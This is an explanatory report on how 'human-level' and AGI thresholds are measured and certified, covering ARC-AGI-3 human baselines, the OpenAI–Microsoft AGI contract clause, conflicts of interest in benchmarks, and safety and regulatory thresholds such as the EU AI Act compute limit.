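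In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity" on the test, but the parity was with people who finished. Astra's 99.9% with OpenAI's settings is also far above the average tester's 48%. Its 62.7% on the standard harness is below human level if the baseline is people who finished, but above it if the baseline is the average tester. The comparison with the average tester is rough because Astra played the private games, but ARC Prize designed those to be harder for people as well, so the average person would probably score below 48% on them.

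### Should evaluators test the model or the whole system?

Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their products work, and the parts may be impossible to separate. Even if evaluators could isolate the model, its score would be a poor guide to how the product performs. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain is also made of connected systems.

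They admit that this has drawbacks. A model would seem to become more intelligent whenever someone wrote better software for it, much as a person might seem more intelligent with a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, questions about historical events no longer test its memory. Burnell and colleagues require, at a minimum, that people get the same tools as the AI.

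Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people AI is compared with should have tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would prefer to compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because such a driver would otherwise be on the road.

ARC Prize reports results with both the standard harness, which lets readers compare models directly, and the Provider Adapter, which shows what a model can do with its developer's own features. The Decoder reports that Chollet allows companies to use their own settings even though he sees "a potential parity issue". Publishing both scores seems right, because the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the software.

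Neither setup reproduces the human conditions exactly. People saw a coloured picture, while the model received a 4,096-cell grid as text. The human players also had no scratch pad, whereas Astra could keep notes.

In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes and another to model the patrols. ARC Prize treats this as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since its human players couldn't run code. Letting them do so would satisfy Burnell and colleagues' rule but change little, because most of the public can't program.

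### Time, cost and help from AI

A system's rank also depends on how long people have to work. *ALE-Bench* (2025) uses programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find to a hard optimisation problem. OpenAI's o4-mini-high earned a rating in the top 11.8% of human contestants, but the paper warns that such ratings probably overstate AI's skill. AI typically did better in short contests than in long ones, where people have time to develop more sophisticated solutions.

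Cost comparisons vary even more, depending on what they include. Astra's best run cost roughly 27 times as much per game as ARC Prize paid its human players. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a player's brain used on a game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity, and Astra's run cost about 500,000 times that per game. The larger ratio is misleading because it compares the full price of a commercial service with the cost of electricity alone.

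In some recent human baselines, participants could use AI tools. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI can build AI agents for business tasks. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and could use Anthropic's coding assistant. The benchmark's agent did worse than the stronger of the two people on most tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people online and let them use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively.

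Baselines from people who use AI are useful to an employer deciding whether to keep a person involved, but much less useful for judging whether AI has reached human level. Someone who can submit the AI's own answer never has to do much worse than the AI, however good it becomes. A test of AGI therefore needs results from people working without AI, even if evaluators also test people who use it.

### Weak baselines and a proposed repair

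*AppSci-Bench* notes that tests of AI agents rarely include comparisons with people. The comparisons that do exist are often poor. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found small samples or convenience samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and no estimates of uncertainty.

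Even a single paper can define "human level" in several ways. *VISTA* (2026), which tests AI on visual games and puzzles, compares it with the median finisher on ARC-AGI-3, the median of all players on a second benchmark, and the average of 16 adults with university degrees on a third.

Human baselines also commonly leave out failed attempts. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates the length of tasks that models can complete without writing out their reasoning. Its human testers, recruited through the researchers' professional networks, solved 495 of 733 problems, and it included only the correct attempts in the human times. METR's time horizons also use only successful human attempts, and they rose when ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures. As with ARC-AGI-3, the omission made AI look worse relative to people.

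*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) warns that AI-generated answers are now contaminating online samples from recruitment sites such as Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and that agents able to use websites could make this much worse. An evaluator might then unknowingly compare an AI with other AIs instead of with people. ARC Prize's in-person sessions avoid this problem but cost more and limit the sample to people who can get to San Francisco.

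Romero and colleagues propose using the whole world's population as the reference. They take questions with known human results and have a language model estimate how many people worldwide would answer each one correctly, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and language. They then convert that share, *p*, into a difficulty level:

level = −log(*p*) ÷ log(*B*)

If *B* is 10, a question that 1% of people can answer is at level 2. The ADeLe scales were designed on the assumption that 10 would suit all 18 kinds of demand, but Romero and colleagues' estimates range from about 1 for comprehension to 32 for the amount of material in a question, with knowledge at 5. At level 3, about one person in 130 would therefore succeed on knowledge, compared with one in 33,000 on the amount of material.

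The worldwide estimates are hard to trust so far. Romero and colleagues checked the method by giving a model the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and having it predict those of the full sample. On one set of reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 when using the subgroup's results directly. On an international school test, however, the predictions correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with 0.83 for the subgroup's own results, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. Nobody has true worldwide results to check against. A global sample would include many people with little schooling, so AI could reach "human level" on academic tasks more easily than under DeepMind's proposal.

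### Reporting rules that would help

A reporting standard already exists for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) calls for developers to report how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how they performed and how their test differed from the AI's. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found noticeable gaps, especially in giving example questions and describing test conditions.

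Claims about AGI need similar rules, with a few additions:

1. Name the comparison group before testing the system.
2. For specialised skills, give the system's rank among all adults and among people who have the skill.
3. Report how many people failed, and give the result with them included.
4. State the time, tools and pay that people had, and whether they could use AI.
5. Test the system with a common harness and with its developer's own settings.
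6. Publish anonymous results for each person.

The sixth rule may be the most useful, because it lets critics recalculate a result for a different group. OpenAI could estimate the average human score on ARC-AGI-3 only because ARC Prize had released its logs.

Under these rules, the translation system's 97 and 40 would appear side by side. Any remaining disagreement about which number matters for AGI would be about the definition of AGI rather than the system. Legg's "typically" suggests comparing the system with adults in general, while "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter suggests comparing it with people who do that work for a living.

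## Who sets a threshold and who certifies that it has been crossed?

Even if people agreed on a definition of AGI, an aggregation rule and a comparison group, someone would still have to decide whether a particular system qualified. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote AGI into a contract in 2019, and for nearly seven years valuable rights depended on that decision. The contract is probably the most serious attempt to act on a single AGI threshold.

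### The AGI clause

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and supplied computing in exchange for access to its technology. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). Exclusive rights to the technology would return to OpenAI once it had built AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* says this was probably an easy concession at the time.

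The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it used the charter's definition of AGI but changed "systems" to "a system". If a thousand specialised programs together outperformed people at most work, but no single program did, they might satisfy the charter but not the contract.

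A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial condition. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that under the agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* explains that this condition was in addition to the definition based on work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and expected no annual profit before 2029.

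The reported condition concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would have had to estimate what OpenAI's systems could earn. That depends on prices and competitors as well as on the systems, so the condition may not have been easier to check than "most economically valuable work", even though it named a sum of money. If five companies built machines that could do every office job, competition might keep profits so low that none of the machines ever counted as AGI. The condition makes more sense as protection for investors. Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of a $92 billion return on its early investments. A threshold of roughly that size would have kept AGI from ending investors' rights before the technology could repay them.

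Until October 2025, OpenAI apparently decided for itself whether it had reached AGI. OpenAI (2025) then announced that it would still make the declaration but that an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Three things depended on the outcome:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, lasted until AGI.
- The revenue-sharing agreement lasted until the panel verified AGI. Reuters puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at about 20% of its revenue.
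- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner, so the companies had already tied those rights to a date instead of the AGI threshold.

The announcement did not specify who would choose the panel, what evidence it would see or how long it could take. The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration. But because only OpenAI could start the process, the panel offered no protection if OpenAI built an AGI and declared it late or not at all.

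On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI took new investment from Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they cut the link between AGI and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Under the April terms, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

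### Why the clause ended

There is some evidence that the AGI clause had become a liability, but this doesn't necessarily mean the two companies had found an AGI threshold unworkable. Before the April change, Reuters had argued that vague terms and huge sums made a contractual dispute almost inevitable. Altman also told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing", so OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop when it arrives. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and buyers would have wanted to know whether Microsoft would receive a fifth of its revenue for years or only until a panel decided that AGI had been reached.

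However, the commercial reasons alone would probably have been enough to prompt the change. Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026) points out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, and that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in it. Microsoft was working with OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and one analyst thought that looser terms would help with regulators worried about customer lock-in. Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share in a fresh step* (2026) also treats the change as another step in loosening the alliance. OpenAI gave flexibility, certainty and predictability as its reasons, and its April statement does not mention AGI.

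Not every investor had dropped such conditions. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that part of Amazon's contribution could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. If the report is right, it is hard to reconcile with what Altman told CNBC.

OpenAI and Microsoft ended the clause and used dates and a cap in place of an event they had trouble defining. Their decision is weak evidence about whether experts could recognise AGI, because there is no public record of the panel ever ruling. It is better evidence about what businesses will accept when a lot of money is at stake.

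Insurers have faced a similar problem with catastrophe bonds, whose investors take on the risk of a rare disaster in return for regular payments. Reuters describes a five-year legal fight between a reinsurer and its bondholders over what a bond covered after a 2008 hurricane. Insurers have since moved toward triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a specific location. Similarly, companies that buy experimental drugs make some payments depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug by a certain date.

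Wind speed works as a trigger because an instrument can measure it. FDA approval depends on expert judgment, but the agency would make that judgment anyway, and neither party to the deal appoints its reviewers. No comparable instrument or agency exists for AGI. The October panel was meant to supply expert judgment, but it had no purpose outside the contract, and its decision would redistribute the contract's money.

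### Who gains from a declaration?

While the clause was in force, OpenAI had a direct financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft had one to resist. Their chief executives favoured very different tests, though money may not have been the reason. Reuters reports that Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had spoken of "senseless benchmark hacking" and preferred to wait for the world economy to grow at 10%. Microsoft's exclusive licence was still in force in February, so Altman's remark evidently didn't count as a declaration.

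By September, declaring AGI no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Brockman said at Astra's launch that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an Axios report cited in Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Tech Trenches also points out that OpenAI published many of Astra's scores but left out GDPval, the OpenAI test closest to the charter's definition of AGI. A company that chooses its own evidence can leave out unfavorable results, though the omission doesn't show that Astra did badly.

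A developer's interests can also affect the tests themselves. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public chatbot ranking, and this version differed substantially from the one it released. Both cases give a certifier good reason to ask who funded a test and exactly which model was tested, though neither shows that anyone invented a score.

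A laboratory that announces AGI may find it easier to raise money, while one that denies having built it may attract less regulation. Knowing that a laboratory has something to gain is therefore not enough to tell whether its claim overstates or understates its progress.

### Examining a definition and its owners

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, sets out the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI), a procedure for examining these problems. It examines whether a definition is clear enough for independent people to reach a verdict with it, and who controls that verdict. It doesn't determine whether a system is an AGI.

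An evaluator rates the definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. Testability: competent people could run a test and agree on the result.
2. Breadth: the definition fixes a range of different domains in advance, or requires the system to cope with conditions it was not prepared for.
3. Autonomy: the definition specifies whether a system must act on its own initiative or whether answering prompts is enough. Either answer earns a high rating, and silence earns a low one.
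4. Comparison: the definition specifies whom or what the system has to match.
5. Stability: the threshold keeps its meaning over time, and any revision applies only to later results.

The evaluator does not add up the ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements the procedure is meant to expose. A separate audit then records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise the rule. The evaluator does not rate these answers, because someone with an interest in the result can still write a good definition.

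Aguilera Briones demonstrates the procedure on a claim that AGI has arrived because current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. The table lists the ratings of five kinds of definition (H for high, P for partial, L for low) and the verdict on the claim under each.

| Kind of definition | Example rated | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Has AGI arrived? |
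|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance on tasks | A composite of common claims | P | L | L | L | L | Yes, if the chosen tasks are accepted as broad enough |
| Economic substitution | OpenAI's charter | P | P | P | P | P | Undecidable without evidence about jobs |
| Levels | Morris and colleagues | P | H | H | P | P | No |
| Psychological profile | Hendrycks and colleagues | H | H | P | H | P | No |
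| Efficient learning | Chollet | H | H | P | H | P | No |

The definitions in the first and fourth rows can both use a well-educated adult as the standard, but the first requires AI to outperform that adult on *many* tasks, while the fourth requires it to match the adult across a whole set of abilities. A claim that AI "beats a well-educated adult" may sound as if it meets the more demanding fourth definition when it meets only the first.

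The "yes" shows less than it seems to. Aguilera Briones constructed both the claim and the performance-based definition from arguments that were in circulation, and the definition doesn't specify which tasks or which humans count, so a loose claim can easily meet it. The evidence is also from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Now that Astra's results have replaced those low scores, the "no" in the last row would have to depend on ARC Prize's caution about what its games measure.

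Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same ratings. Other people might well rate the definitions differently. Hendrycks and colleagues get a high rating for comparison because they refer to population norms, but most of their pass marks did not come from testing adults. The version of the charter that Aguilera Briones rates covers systems that work "at or above human level", whereas the charter itself requires them to *outperform* humans. A panel would need the exact wording in front of it, because even a careful paper about definitions can weaken a requirement by accident.

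The audit is the more original part, and it also covers people who have no say in a definition. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their clause whenever it stopped suiting them, but a government that had copied the same threshold into its own rules would have had no part in those talks. Aguilera Briones focuses especially on Latin America, where 19 countries account for about 6.6% of world output but receive only 1.12% of global investment in AI. Such countries can't write every standard themselves, but they could pay for enough expertise to dispute an imported one, check how it applies locally and refuse a revision, which is far cheaper than building a leading AI model.

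### Thresholds that do not mention AGI

In the week of Brockman's announcement, OpenAI also applied a different kind of threshold, the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them largely by itself. Business Standard reports that Astra was the first model to reach it. Astra had found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI restricted the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. It later abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI could make both decisions without settling whether a model was an AGI.

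OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold and also judged that Astra had crossed it. According to Aguilera Briones, OpenAI's framework leaves final decisions to the company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group, and the company publishes its reasons when it changes the rules. Anthropic's framework adds risk reports, a public record of changes and an aim to have outsiders review its decisions, but Anthropic still certifies its own models. Governments did not certify the crossing in September either. The American review that Brockman cited was voluntary and gave no clearance, and Europe has no check before release, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

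Companies have different incentives with safety thresholds than with AGI. A company that finds its model over a safety threshold has to restrict a product it wants to sell, so it is mainly tempted to find the model just under the threshold. OpenAI's finding about Astra is therefore more believable than a declaration of AGI would have been, even if a reputation for dangerous power also attracts some customers.

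The European Union's AI Act uses a number. As adopted in 2024, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations to train it. By a common rule of thumb, the number of calculations is

6 × parameters × words or word fragments in the training text

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. A developer can calculate this before training starts. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

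Computing power is only a proxy for ability. A better training method could produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and a wasteful one could produce a mediocre model above it. To allow for both errors, the law lets a developer argue that its model is an exception and lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold. The Commission can also update the threshold as technology changes.

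| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | Who certifies | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause, October 2025 terms | Meeting the contract's definition of AGI | OpenAI declares, a panel verifies | Exclusive rights and revenue sharing end |
| OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards, which for Astra included restricted access |
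| AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training | The developer notifies, the Commission can designate | Duties to assess risks and report incidents |

The AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" but not AGI. A model qualifies if it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is a much lower bar than most definitions of AGI set, and ordinary chatbots meet it. Legislators could therefore regulate general-purpose models without deciding when AI becomes as general as a person.

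### Should anything happen automatically?

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators of AI progress as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when a system reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They add that AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

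If anything, that last observation supports automatic triggers. Governments had not tied any of those milestones to an automatic response, and when nobody has promised to act at a threshold, people can watch a system cross it and do nothing.

Despite the warning, the review recommends explicit triggers for *reassessment*, which would oblige officials to reconsider their plans but not to adopt a particular new one. Sarma and colleagues also want different evidence for different policies. Security measures should respond to what a model can do before its release, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait for observed effects on jobs, provided governments have already built the programmes and set aside the money.

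They also want institutions that forecast AI to be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. The review falls a little short of this, since models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, though researchers directed them and checked and revised the text.

### A fixed line or expert judgment

A threshold set in advance will sometimes give the wrong answer. A hurricane can ruin a city with winds slightly below the speed specified in a catastrophe bond, and the bond won't pay out. The threshold is also partly arbitrary, because it draws an exact boundary around a vague concept. But as with the terms of a public bet, nobody can change it after seeing the result.

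Experts can notice what a threshold misses, such as a model that passes every test because its developer trained it on them. But their judgment is reliable only to the extent that they are independent. For example, OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with another project, and to start helping it, if that project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and is close to building AGI first. A typical condition would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Since OpenAI would judge both the rival's values and its chances, it could nearly always find a reason to keep competing.

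How certain a certifier ought to be depends on what the verdict is for. Let *C* be the cost of a false alarm, *L* the cost of missing a real crossing and *p* the probability that the system has crossed the threshold. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, so it is better to act when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If missing a dangerous capability would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, a company should add safeguards once the probability of that capability passes 10%. If wrongly declaring AGI and failing to recognize it would misdirect the same amount of money under a contract, the parties should declare it only once the probability passes 50%. The same evidence could therefore justify both restricting a model and refusing to call it an AGI. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that an early-warning rule can reasonably tolerate false positives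 that a rule for public verdicts can't. This is a strong reason not to attach safeguards, payments and regulations to a single AGI threshold.

A rule can also combine a fixed threshold with expert judgment. The AI Act applies a numerical threshold by default but allows for exceptions when someone makes a good case against the result. Companies and governments could do the same with measures of ability. A test result would stand unless a panel overruled it within a fixed time and published its reasons. The developer could not then delay action merely by prolonging the argument.

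### What a workable procedure would have needed in September

If the October 2025 terms had still been in force when Brockman welcomed the AGI era, and OpenAI had formally declared AGI, a panel would have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" included with only the contract's definition to guide it. About a fifth of OpenAI's revenue would have depended on the answer. The companies could have made most of the troublesome decisions in 2025, before either knew what Astra could do.

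OpenAI and Microsoft could have agreed on a fixed basket of jobs and said which workers the system had to beat. They could have chosen the tests and required OpenAI to submit every result, so that it couldn't leave out GDPval. Each company could have named one member of the panel, and those two could have chosen a third who had no financial interest in either company and could not consult for them afterwards. Microsoft, and perhaps a public body, could also have had the right to request a ruling. The panel would have needed access to the model, a deadline, and a rule for settling disagreements among its members. Its verdict would have applied to a named model version and harness, and any changes to the tests would have applied only to later claims.

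Under those rules, the case would probably not have been close. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, and OpenAI offered no evidence that Astra outperformed people at most paid work. The hardest remaining question would have been whether that work included physical jobs, which two companies negotiating over billions of dollars could have settled in a sentence.
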